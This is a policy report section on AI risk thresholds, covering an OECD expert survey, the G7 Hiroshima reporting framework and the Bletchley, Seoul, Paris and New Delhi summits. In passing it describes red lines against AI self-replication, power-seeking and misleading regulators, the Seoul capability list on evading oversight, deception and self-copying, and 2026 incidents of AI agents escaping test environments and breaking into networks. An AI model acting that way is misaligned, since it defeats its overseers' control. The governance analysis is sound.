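| Training compute | 0.28 | Picking out systems for closer scrutiny (0.68) | Further risk assessment (0.97) |
| Capability | 1.13 | Deciding when a system needs more safeguards (1.21) | Adding safeguards (1.23) |
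| Red line | 1.01 | Deciding when to withdraw or shut down a system (1.07) | Telling the company's board (1.38) |
| Risk | 1.07 | Informing the decision to deploy (1.22) | Further scrutiny before deployment (1.49) |
| Other, such as type of user or release strategy | 0.94 | Not asked | Not asked |

The experts disagreed most about whether some thresholds should use compute, with a standard deviation of 0.97. A group split evenly between "somewhat agree" and "somewhat disagree" would score 1, so the disagreement was moderate. There was far more agreement that compute should not be the sole test of whether a system poses unacceptable risk (1.20). Respondents tended to oppose a single compute threshold (−0.53) and only weakly supported having at least two (0.24). On the latter, 24.2% neither agreed nor disagreed and 13.7% said they didn't know, the highest "don't know" figure for any statement.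 They also only weakly supported checking systems before training (0.46), even though compute's main appeal is that it makes such a check possible.

On capability thresholds, the experts mostly endorsed what leading companies say they do. They wanted extra safeguards when a system crosses a threshold, but were less sure that crossing one should determine whether to deploy the system (0.79) or pause its development (0.50). On pausing development, 21.7% neither agreed nor disagreed. Support was higher (0.83) for pausing only when a company lacks adequate safeguards. The experts preferred to base these thresholds on threat models (1.05), which describe how a harm could come about, rather than on uplift studies (0.61), which measure how much a model helps people with a task.

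The experts surveyed agreed that capability thresholds should exist, but by their own account nobody could yet specify one fully. In the survey, a capability threshold included adequate safeguards, and respondents agreed just as firmly (1.13) that nobody yet knows which safeguards would be adequate for which capabilities. They also thought that existing evaluations were too limited (1.21) and that many risks lacked an agreed threat model (1.06).

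Respondents supported stopping most firmly when a company crosses a red line. They agreed that the company should then pause development and deployment (1.27) and tell an independent public body (1.35) and the government (1.26). As examples, the paper reprints five red lines that Western and Chinese scientists proposed in Beijing in March 2024. Under these, no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, unduly increase its own power, or substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. AI systems also should not be able to carry out cyberattacks on their own that cause serious financial losses, or to consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they might cross the other lines.

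The survey did not ask whether respondents accepted any of these five red lines, so their support was for red lines in general. Even the scientists' wording leaves a lot undecided. For example, a regulator applying the cyberattack line to the attacks behind California's 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI would have to decide how large a loss counts as serious.

For risk thresholds, the experts favoured a level above which risk is unacceptable (1.25) and a lower level below which a system needs no further safeguards (0.91). Between the two, they thought companies should keep adding safeguards unless the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit (0.90). Safety regulators in other industries already use this rule. But a statement proposing nearly the same idea, with two tiers of risk thresholds, one for unacceptable and one for broadly acceptable risk, averaged 0.02. Some respondents may have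 been unsure what a "tier" was or wanted more than two.

Respondents also had no clear favourite among the methods for setting the numbers. Support was almost equal for expert opinion (0.63), thresholds from other dangerous industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). Respondents agreed somewhat more strongly that thresholds from other industries might not apply to AI at all (0.82). They did not favour basing thresholds on the risks people accept in everyday activities such as driving (−0.02).

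The statement that risk estimates are too unreliable for a strict rule, such as forbidding the deployment of any system above a risk threshold, scored 0.00, which may be the most revealing result. The same respondents wanted thresholds to be enforceable. These views are compatible if authorities enforce a duty to investigate further when a system crosses a threshold, which was the response that respondents liked best. But that duty would be much weaker than the aviation rules that people often cite as a model for AI.

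### Who should set them and who should check

Respondents rejected thresholds set by AI companies alone more strongly than anything else in the survey (−1.43). They also opposed letting companies set thresholds for now and handing the task to governments later (−1.03), and mildly opposed governments acting alone (−0.42). They were neutral on governments setting outer limits and companies filling in the details (−0.03). They preferred thresholds set by panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and people affected by the risks (1.08).

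Hardly anyone sets thresholds this way. New York law, for instance, requires large developers to write their own capability thresholds. The 2024 paper *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which consultation participants recommended more often than any other publication, instead calls regulators the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds. A panel could advise a regulator, which would make the two views compatible. If the panel made the decision itself, someone would have to choose its members, and the survey had no question about who that should be.

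Distrust of companies probably explains much of this. Respondents agreed strongly that conflicts of interest could affect how thresholds are set (1.54) and that companies might play down risks, deliberately or not, to stay below them (1.44). They preferred to have accredited third parties (1.28) check whether a system had crossed a threshold, rather than state bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79). They wanted checks before deployment (1.46), at regular intervals (1.41) and with every new version (1.30). At the current pace of releases, checking this often would require many more accredited evaluators or much faster tests.

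### Industry, campaigners and researchers

Private-sector respondents differed from the others mainly on outside scrutiny. They leaned against using compute to choose which systems to examine (−0.17 versus 0.79 for everyone else) and against setting separate thresholds for models that anyone can download (−0.42 versus 0.52). They also agreed less strongly that a company should tell an independent public body when a system crosses a capability threshold (0.50 versus 1.33).

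The comparison seems to rest on very few people. Every reported private-sector average is a multiple of 1/12, and every average for the other group is a multiple of 1/33, as would happen if 12 people from companies and 33 others had answered. On open models, the gap could be anywhere between 0.4 and 1.45 points, given the reported margin of error. The direction of these differences is believable, but the estimates of their size are not very reliable.

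The written contributions from industry were also cautious. The App Association's *Comments of ACT* (2024), a one-page letter from a trade body for small technology firms, supports "responsible and pro-innovation governance" but proposes no threshold. It asks the OECD to align with the association's own AI principles and with its framework for dividing responsibility for AI in healthcare.

In *The Limits of Thresholds*, a primer that participants cited in the consultation, the AI developer Cohere advises governments to supplement or replace compute thresholds, adjust them over time and define more clearly how to count FLOP. The primer draws on work by Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research arm, who also took part in the consultation. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that the link between compute and risk is "highly uncertain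 and rapidly changing", and that people overestimate how well they can predict what a model of a given size will be able to do. Cohere has a commercial interest in how governments regulate models, but many respondents with no such interest made the same criticism.

Civil-society groups put more weight on the danger of waiting. In *AI risk thresholds policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit*, written for the Paris summit rather than the consultation, the think tank Centre for Future Generations calls for interim risk thresholds that governments would keep revising. It accepts that AI lacks the scientific and experimental evidence behind thresholds in older industries, but argues that capabilities are growing too fast for governments to wait for that evidence. In September 2025, a civil-society post on the OECD website promoted the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments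 to reach a political agreement on red lines by the end of 2026.

Both sides accept that the measurements are poor. Hooker sees this as a reason to rely on them less, while the Centre for Future Generations sees it as a reason to start with rough thresholds and improve them. Which approach is better probably depends on what the threshold triggers. A rough threshold is good enough for deciding which models get extra tests, since a mistake wastes a few weeks of work. It is much harder to defend when crossing it leads to a halt, or when a model below it gets no scrutiny at all.

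### The Paris session

The survey team first presented preliminary results to the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures on 14 November 2024. According to OECD (2025), the summary of that meeting, some participants questioned whether thresholds were the right tool in every case. They argued that a threshold makes sense where danger rises steeply beyond some point, giving speed limits as an example, but makes less sense where risk grows gradually or depends on what people use a system for. Some experts also wanted to separate the question of how much risk society should tolerate, which is a value judgement, from the question of how much risk a system poses, which researchers can investigate.

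On 7 February 2025 the OECD and the UK's AI institute held a two-hour public session on thresholds in Paris, alongside the AI Action Summit. According to the programme, OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), Perset presented the survey and Trager moderated two panels. The first panel, on whether to have thresholds at all, included specialists in nuclear safety and aerospace, the EU's AI Office, the non-profit SaferAI and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The second, on setting thresholds in practice, had speakers from Google DeepMind, Meta, the UK institute and Humane Intelligence, which evaluates AI.

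The OECD and the UK institute summarised the discussion in a post, also called *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Participants disagreed over whether numerical thresholds from aviation and nuclear power can be applied to AI. They also discussed how to translate one kind of threshold into another. A government might state a tolerable level of risk, but a tester can only report what an AI system does, and linking the two requires a model of how harm happens.

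An invented example shows where this goes wrong. Suppose governments will accept at most a one in 1,000 chance per year of a certain kind of attack. If 50 groups attempt it each year and each has a one in 100,000 chance of success, the yearly risk is about one in 2,000. An AI model that triples each group's chances raises the risk to about three in 2,000, which is over the limit. But if only ten groups are trying, the same model raises the risk from one in 10,000 to three in 10,000, well under the limit. The model's test results are the same in both cases. Whether it exceeds the limit depends on the number of groups, which nobody knows precisely and which more careful testing of the model would not reveal. Participants said that uncertainty about such modelling had led organisations to set thresholds in quite different ways.

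Participants saw agreement emerging on which dangers to cover. Companies' frameworks often have capability thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks and for AI systems acting autonomously. Some participants worried that this was groupthink and wanted the list reviewed against a wider range of harms. Others warned against applying one standard of proof to every risk, because there was far more evidence about cybercrime, which has a long record, than about loss of control over an autonomous system, which had almost never been documented. The 2026 incidents have since provided some evidence on autonomy, though far less than exists for cybercrime.

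Participants also valued studies that observe people using a model, because these can reveal risks that testers did not anticipate. The organisers listed unanswered questions, including how to stop companies from gaming the measurements and how to build consensus between AI specialists and everyone else. They did not propose a threshold or a process for agreeing on one.

### How much the survey can support

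The organisers mostly invited people who already advised the OECD, and 213 of the 379 invited did not take part. Those who did are well informed, but many of them know one another's work. Schuett, the survey's lead author, co-wrote the paper that consultation participants recommended most. Markus Anderljung, another co-author of that paper, answered the survey. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the second most recommended paper, took part in both the survey and the consultation. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a new field, and the survey's authors did ask outside researchers to check the questions for bias. Still, the survey is not fully independent of the literature it appears to confirm.

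Where the respondents come from matters more for an international threshold. The published figures name four countries, all G7 members, and group the rest under "others", so readers cannot tell whether Chinese researchers agree with American ones. Fewer people also answered the later questions. Around 160 rated the qualities that thresholds should have, but only about 116 said what should happen after a threshold is crossed.

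The survey's wording probably raised the scores. *Survey on Thresholds for Advanced AI Systems* acknowledges that respondents were never asked outright whether thresholds are a good idea, and that a long series of statements about how to design them may have implied that they are. Only seven of the average scores it discusses fall below zero. People often agree with reasonable-sounding statements, and few experts would object to thresholds being "justified". The rejections are therefore more informative, especially the rejection of thresholds set by companies alone.

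Respondents also answered before some important events. DeepSeek released R1 three months after the survey closed, and the model's performance with relatively little compute would probably have further lowered support for compute thresholds. The EU's duties for general-purpose models did not yet apply, so nobody could judge how its compute threshold worked in practice. The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents escaped their test environments, might have made experts more willing to support a pause. Only a repeat of the survey could test these guesses.

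The survey's most serious limitation is that none of its 98 statements proposes a number of FLOP, a test score or a probability of harm. Two officials could both strongly agree that there should be a threshold for unacceptable risk while one has in mind a yearly chance of one in 1,000 and the other one in a million. Respondents were also unsure whether they wanted numbers. The statement that thresholds should be numerical, or at least ranges of numbers, averaged 0.62, and 32.2% neither agreed nor disagreed with it, the highest share for any statement. The survey is good evidence that experts dislike certain arrangements, such as companies setting thresholds alone or relying solely on one compute figure, but it doesn't show where a government should set a threshold.

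### What the OECD did next

When it opened the consultation, the OECD said the results would inform further research and "products" for policymakers and industry. At the November 2024 meeting, Yuko Harayama, head of the Global Partnership's centre in Tokyo, proposed one possible product, a 2025 project to find red lines for high-risk industries that were both technically achievable and politically feasible. The OECD's report on future AI risks had listed red lines among ten policy priorities, according to The Living Library's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*. One expert called the proposal timely but warned that bans could also block useful applications. The group decided that its strength lay in scenarios, which are structured accounts of how AI might develop and what could follow.

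In February 2026, the OECD published *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, which considers how far AI might advance by the end of the decade. Its co-authors include Sugimoto and Perset, who worked on the threshold survey. The list of OECD work on Choi's personal website (Choi, *Projects*) includes the consultation and the Paris panel but no later project on thresholds.

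As of December 2026, the OECD does not appear to have issued a recommendation, a proposed figure or a second survey based on the findings. An organisation that works by consensus can publish scenarios more easily, because a government can accept a description of several possible futures without committing to act in any of them. The OECD continues to address the wider subject, and that December it published *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a post prompted by AI agents' escapes from their test environments.

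## The G7 Hiroshima Process and its company reports

While the OECD was asking experts how to set thresholds, it was also working, at the G7's request, on a way for companies to report what they already do about the risks of advanced AI. The G7 countries had launched the Hiroshima AI Process to discuss the new models at their summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT. Their ministers adopted two main texts that December, and the leaders then endorsed them (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*). The International Guiding Principles are for everyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses advanced AI. The International Code of Conduct is more detailed and lists 11 actions for developers, such as identifying and reducing risks, reporting publicly and helping people recognise AI-generated content.

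Both texts are voluntary, so at first it was hard to tell who was following the code. In March 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 committed in its Trento Declaration to monitor adherence to the code, with the OECD's help. The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer and launched it in Paris on 7 February 2025, the same day it held a public session there on thresholds.

### The questionnaire

The first version had 39 questions under seven headings, most of them open-ended.

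| Heading | Questions | What the organisation explains |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | How it classifies risks, tests systems and uses outside experts |
| Risk management and information security | 8 | How it acts on test results and protects its models and data |
| Transparency reporting | 5 | What it publishes about its systems' abilities and limits |
| Governance and incident management | 8 | How it trains staff, and how it records and shares incidents |
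| Content authentication | 2 | How people can tell that they are dealing with AI or its output |
| Safety research and investment | 4 | What research it does or funds |
| Human and global interests | 4 | How it tries to spread the benefits of AI |

The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* does not ask for a threshold in any of its 39 questions. The closest questions cover how an organisation defines "unreasonable risks", how it tests whether a system is fit to leave development, and how it uses tests to decide what to do about risks. A company can answer all three without revealing at what point it would hold a model back.

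Any organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI can take part if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD's AI Principles. China meets none of these conditions, so DeepSeek cannot report. The OECD estimates that the form takes three to four hours, and organisations are supposed to complete it every year.

The OECD publishes each report in full on its OECD.AI website. Its staff check that the organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The organisation itself attests that its answers are true, and the staff don't verify this. The OECD warns readers that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code.

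The OECD can remove an organisation from the list for giving inaccurate information or for acting inconsistently with its report. But nobody routinely checks the reports, so the OECD would probably learn of a false answer only from a journalist or whistleblower. It can also remove organisations that miss the yearly update, though in November 2026 its public list still included SoftBank, whose only report dates from April 2025. The OECD may just be keeping old reports available.

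### What OpenAI reported about thresholds

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes two capability thresholds, although no question required it to. In its answer on classifying risks, OpenAI explains that it scores its models under the Preparedness Framework, its own safety policy. If a model's capabilities score "High", OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risks before it deploys the model. If they score "Critical", it must have such safeguards before it develops the model any further.

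OpenAI also describes something closer to a risk threshold. It rates risks by likelihood and impact, then sorts them into those it can accept, those it must reduce and those it must avoid or escalate.

The answers on risk leave out most of what another government would need to use these thresholds. OpenAI names the areas it tests, including biological, chemical and cyber capabilities and the ability to act autonomously, but doesn't explain there what a model must be able to do to score "High" or "Critical". It also doesn't specify which test results would determine the score, or how low the risk must be for OpenAI to consider it sufficiently minimised. OpenAI's senior leaders review the evaluations and safeguards before a major launch, and a committee of its board oversees their decisions. The Preparedness Framework gives more detail, but OpenAI can rewrite that document without changing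 its report to the OECD.

Anthropic disclosed much less in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). Its answer to the same question on classifying risks is a single sentence that refers readers to the "Transparency Hub" on its website, and most of its other answers do the same. Bogen and colleagues count 10 pages in Anthropic's report, 30 in OpenAI's and 60 in Microsoft's. Anthropic does publish its thresholds in its own safety framework, but an official comparing the two companies still has to read both of their policies, which the official could have done without the OECD's questionnaire.

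### The first round

In September 2025 the OECD published *How are AI developers managing risks?*, an analysis of the first 20 reports. (The OECD's website now gives the number as 25, the number of organisations that had reported by the end of that year.) Larger developers tended to have more advanced ways of assessing systemic and society-wide risks, according to MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025). Smaller ones concentrated on specific risks and often shared information directly with clients through their contracts.

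The difference is plausible, because a company that sells one product to a few businesses has less reason to study that product's effects on society. But it rests on few cases. Bogen and colleagues list only five of the 20 organisations as having fewer than 250 employees, and one of those was a preparatory school in South Korea. The comparison also relies on what each organisation chose to write about itself, and large companies have more staff to write their reports.

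The OECD (2025) presented the results positively, saying that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more secure. The OECD administers the framework, so it has an interest in its success. The reports show what steps companies say they are taking, but not how well those steps work. In *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (2025), Hersey notes that the answers varied widely, partly because the questionnaire had so little structure, and that companies emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. Some of the good practice in these voluntary reports may therefore result from binding law.

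Bogen and colleagues reviewed the 24 reports available by late November 2025, surveyed people who work on AI and interviewed some of those involved. They found the reports hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details about particular models and one mainly discussed its models. Most didn't clearly separate current practices from those they were piloting or planning. They described their safety tests but rarely gave results, such as error rates.

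The companies best able to give details didn't always do so. According to Bogen and colleagues, some developers of the most general models wrote at length about their policies but were vague about how they work in practice, and others mostly supplied links. Links also make a poor record, because a company can change the linked page. Someone studying Anthropic's report in 2027 may not be able to tell what its answers were in April 2025.

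Google, Microsoft and Amazon all submitted reports, and all three donate to the Brookings Institution, which published the study. One author had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time it came out. These connections might explain the study's optimism about the framework, but its criticism of the largest developers is fairly blunt, and anyone can check it against the published reports.

### Version 2.0

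The OECD launched a second version of the reporting framework on 28 May 2026, alongside a meeting of the G7's digital ministers in Paris and shortly before the leaders' summit at Évian in June. According to OECD (2026), the main aim was to make reporting easier, especially for small and medium-sized firms. Model developers, companies that build applications on their models and organisations that only use AI can now each focus on the questions relevant to them. The OECD also updated the framework to cover AI agents and linked it to the OECD catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, so that organisations can cite the tools they use.

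The seven headings remain, but some questions have changed, and organisations now answer through both multiple choice and free text, as Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications explains in its handbook for participants. Multiple choice should make comparison easier, since anyone can count how many developers gave a particular answer. It also makes an impressive answer easier to give, because a company that once had to describe its testing in a paragraph might now only need to tick a box. The OECD still doesn't verify what organisations submit.

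Some of the organisations that answer the questions also help to write them. Microsoft says it took part in an OECD-led task force that developed version 2.0, according to IT Brief Australia. Consulting companies makes sense because they know which questions are practical, but they are unlikely to press for questions that would embarrass them. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force for the first version had themselves submitted a report by the time of Bogen and colleagues' study.

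By 19 November 2026 the OECD's public list had 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. The OECD published 31 of the 2026 reports on 2 October. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI reported for the second time, and Cohere for the first.

When version 2.0 came out, the OECD named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to use it, but only about 20 of them had a 2026 report on the list by 19 November. Amazon, SoftBank and the French model developer Mistral AI were among those without one. Some may still report, because the OECD accepts submissions at any time, but they have missed the 1 September cut-off for its next analysis.

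Government encouragement seems to increase reporting. France had no reports in 2025 and ten in 2026, the year it held the G7 presidency. Japan, which started the process, supplied nine of the first 24. No organisation based in Britain or Italy appears on the list for either year, although both countries are in the G7.

Many of the newcomers have little to do with frontier AI. They include RATP, which runs much of the public transport in Paris, and Malt, an online marketplace for freelancers. Their reports may be useful to other firms adopting AI, but neither is likely to train a model that comes near a threshold for dangerous capabilities. The number of reports is thus a poor measure of how much the framework reveals about the most advanced systems, because one detailed report from a leading developer would reveal more about them than dozens from companies using its products.

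### The Friends Group

The G7 has also sought support for the process beyond its members through the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group. By January 2026 the group had grown to 57 countries and one region, according to Bogen and colleagues. Its governments support the aim of safe, secure and trustworthy AI. A separate Partners Community of 27 companies and international organisations helps these governments put the process into practice and encourages developers to report.

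The Friends Group is wider than the Global Partnership on AI, with members including Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates. But joining it doesn't make a country's companies eligible to report. Bogen and colleagues counted 13 Friends Group countries whose organisations could not take part, including those four, although the status of three EU countries on the list was unclear. They recommended opening the framework to all of the group's members. That would add little work for the OECD, since its staff don't assess the answers, and it would let the Emirates' AI developers report on the same terms as American ones.

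### What the reports are good for

Before the framework, companies had no common international place to describe how they manage AI risks. A government without its own AI institute can now read what several leading developers say they do, free of charge and without negotiating with each of them. Business customers can look for weaknesses in a supplier's answers. Some organisations also found reporting useful internally, because it made them work out who was responsible for what and where their policies had gaps. The evidence for this internal benefit comes mainly from organisations that chose to take part, and they may be the ones that expected to gain from it.

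Few people seem to use the reports so far. About half of the 110 respondents to Bogen and colleagues' survey had heard of the framework but didn't know it in detail. The researchers recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the group probably knew more about AI governance than the average official or corporate buyer.

Stricter reporting could also reduce participation. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the participating organisations and met objections when they proposed ranking or scoring the reports. Bogen and colleagues expect some companies to resist closer comparison if it would expose weaknesses. They suggest that governments favour companies with good reports when awarding contracts or funding, and that companies disclose which parts of their reports an independent auditor has examined. Outside audits would improve the reports'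 credibility more than anything announced for version 2.0, but small firms might not be able to afford them, so the OECD could expect audits only from developers of frontier models.

Developers in different countries already get the same questions under the framework, which is its most useful feature for setting a shared threshold. Two companies might both report that they add safeguards when a model becomes dangerous at hacking. One might mean a model that can break into a well-defended network unaided, and the other a model that noticeably helps a beginner. Both reports would be true, but a model could cross the second company's threshold long before the first's. Governments could uncover such differences by asking each developer what a model must do to cross its threshold, which test determines whether it has, and what happens next.

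Questions like these would show how far apart existing thresholds are, though they would not produce a common one. Any company that has already published a safety framework could answer them fairly easily. But a company with an unusually lax threshold would have good reason to stop reporting, and under a voluntary scheme the most the OECD could do in response is take it off the list.

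## The AI summits and the promise made in Seoul

The G7's questionnaire collects what companies choose to disclose about their own thresholds. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments promised to work on thresholds themselves and set a deadline. Seoul was the second in a series of AI summits that began in Britain in 2023 and went on to Paris and New Delhi. The series has no treaty or permanent secretariat. Each host largely sets its own agenda, so a promise made at one summit depends on the next host taking it up.

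### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, with about 150 people attending. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a joint text with the EU, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, but agreed only to "respective" policies for dealing with them, which could differ with national circumstances. This flexibility probably helped the United States and China accept the same text.

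The declaration contains no thresholds, but people at the summit discussed them. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), participants suggested that governments might presume a model dangerous until its developer proves it safe. Governments could apply this rule to all current models, or only to those that reach certain capability thresholds, which would work as "gates" before release. Participants also suggested setting standards for how often a model may fail or surprise people. They agreed to return to these ideas at the next summits, in South Korea and France.

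### What ministers promised in Seoul

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Ten countries and the EU agreed there to cooperate on safety science, which led to the network of national AI institutes. The promise on thresholds is in the last part of the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU issued on the second day.

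The ministers wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academics "to identify thresholds at which the level of risk" from frontier AI "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". They also planned to define the model capabilities that could pose severe risks. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration in advance of the AI Action Summit", the next in the series, which opened in Paris less than nine months later.

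The promise was weakly worded. The ministers planned to look for thresholds and hoped to have proposals ready, but they didn't commit to adopting any. In its press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK government said countries had agreed "to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers' own text never calls the thresholds shared, so a signatory could later argue that each country had kept the right to set its own.

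Under the phrase "absent appropriate mitigations", a tester would have to measure how dangerous a model is without safeguards. A model that gives detailed help with a chemical weapon when its safeguards are off would be over the threshold, even if it refuses every such request when they are on. Somebody would then have to judge whether its refusals are reliable enough for release. The ministers did not say who, and they did not require developers to notify anyone or hold anything back when a model crossed the threshold.

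They named two groups of capabilities. One is the ability to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. The other is the ability or tendency to evade human oversight. A model might do this by getting around its safeguards, by manipulating and deceiving people, or by copying and adapting itself without explicit human approval.

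The list omits cyberattacks, although many of the same governments had singled out cybersecurity at Bletchley six months earlier. The omission looks worse in hindsight because several of the incidents that alarmed officials in 2026 involved AI agents breaking into computer networks. A regulator could count some of those cases as evading oversight, since the agents had escaped from test environments, but could not count an attack that a person ordered. The weapons clause also leaves out help to governments, so it would not clearly cover a model that sped up a small state's biological weapons programme.

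China's representatives came to Seoul and joined the ministers' discussions, but China is not on the list of signatories, and MLex (2024) reported that it was "not part of the agreements". Brazil, which had joined the Bletchley Declaration, isn't on the list either.

### What companies promised

On the first day of the Seoul summit, 16 companies agreed to a separate text, available as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Nine were American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, and Zhipu of China. Zhipu promised to set thresholds, although the Chinese government had not. Four more companies joined later, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit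 2024* (2024) page records additions on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit.

The companies' promise was more demanding than the governments'. Each company promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable". It would explain how it had chosen them, give examples of intolerable situations and check how close its models were to the thresholds. Home governments could contribute "as appropriate". The companies also accepted that outsiders or staff should be able to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Each company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not bring the risk below its threshold.

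All of this was voluntary, and the companies reserved the right to change their approach if they publicly explained why. But each committed to publish a safety framework by a firm deadline, the Paris summit.

By December 2025, ten months after that deadline, 12 of the 20 companies had published one, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Six companies had published nothing: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, and the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Some may have a private framework, because companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give one to the European Commission's AI Office. DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments.

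Some of the 12 frameworks lack elements that the companies promised. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, updated December 2025), nine have capability thresholds, nine have conditions for halting deployment, and eight have conditions for halting development.

The thresholds are often vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 documents on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept, often because they used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

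Those scores are low partly because the criteria are strict. The researchers worked at SaferAI, and at least one of them had helped to write the risk management scheme behind the criteria. They also scored only written commitments, so a careful company with a thin document would do badly. Their comparison between companies is harder to dismiss. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 51%, nearly three times the median.

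They also found that several companies measure a model's risk relative to what competitors have already released. If every company does this, each new model can be slightly more dangerous than the last without crossing a threshold, because the baseline rises too. A threshold set by governments in absolute terms would prevent this.

### Paris, February 2025

By the time leaders met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, two of the main governments behind the Seoul promise had changed. Labour had replaced Rishi Sunak's Conservatives in Britain, and Donald Trump had succeeded Joe Biden in the United States. France had also renamed the event the AI Action Summit and widened its agenda to include jobs, energy and AI projects in the public interest.

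Three days before the summit, EU governments received the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Council of the European Union, 2025) for adoption. It has six main priorities, including wider access to AI and avoiding concentrated markets. In a short paragraph on safety, the participants praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". The statement contains no thresholds and doesn't mention the proposals that ministers had hoped to have ready. The deadline passed without a shared threshold, and governments did not set a new deadline. The closest follow-up was an expert session on thresholds that the OECD and the UK's AI institute held alongside the summit.

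Participants from more than 100 countries attended the Paris summit, according to Digital Watch's copy of the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). Sixty countries signed the statement, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. China was among them this time, as Hallam (2025) also reported in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*.

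The American refusal fitted the new administration's policy. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Britain gave nearly the opposite reason: a government spokesperson said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and didn't properly address the harder questions about national security. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, struggled to find anything in the text that the government could disagree with.

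If Britain did object to a lack of substance, others shared that objection. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with AI risk, urged countries not to sign because it considered the statement vague and unambitious, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity". *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says the summit turned to "boosterism" when it was supposed to continue the work begun at Bletchley. But none of these critics could make the new American administration accept a stronger text.

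### New Delhi, February 2026

India called the fourth summit the AI Impact Summit and changed the purpose again, this time to spreading AI's benefits to poorer countries. The declaration came out late on Saturday 21 February, a day after most people expected it, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). At first 88 countries and international organisations endorsed it, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later put the number at 91. The United States and Britain were among the endorsers again, and Bhavsar (2026), in *AI Impact Summit 2026*, also lists China and the EU. Britain's support is a little inconsistent with the explanation it gave the year before, because this text was at least as general.

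One of the New Delhi Declaration's seven pillars is "secure and trusted AI". The others include access to AI resources, economic growth, science and training, according to The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes the declaration's principles as voluntary. Governments did not adopt a risk threshold or renew the Seoul promise. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, pointed instead to more than $250 billion in promised infrastructure investment, according to NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration*.

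| Text | Endorsed by | US | China | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | None |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | A plan to identify them |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 60 countries | No | Yes | None |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 88, later 91, countries and organisations | Yes | Yes | None |

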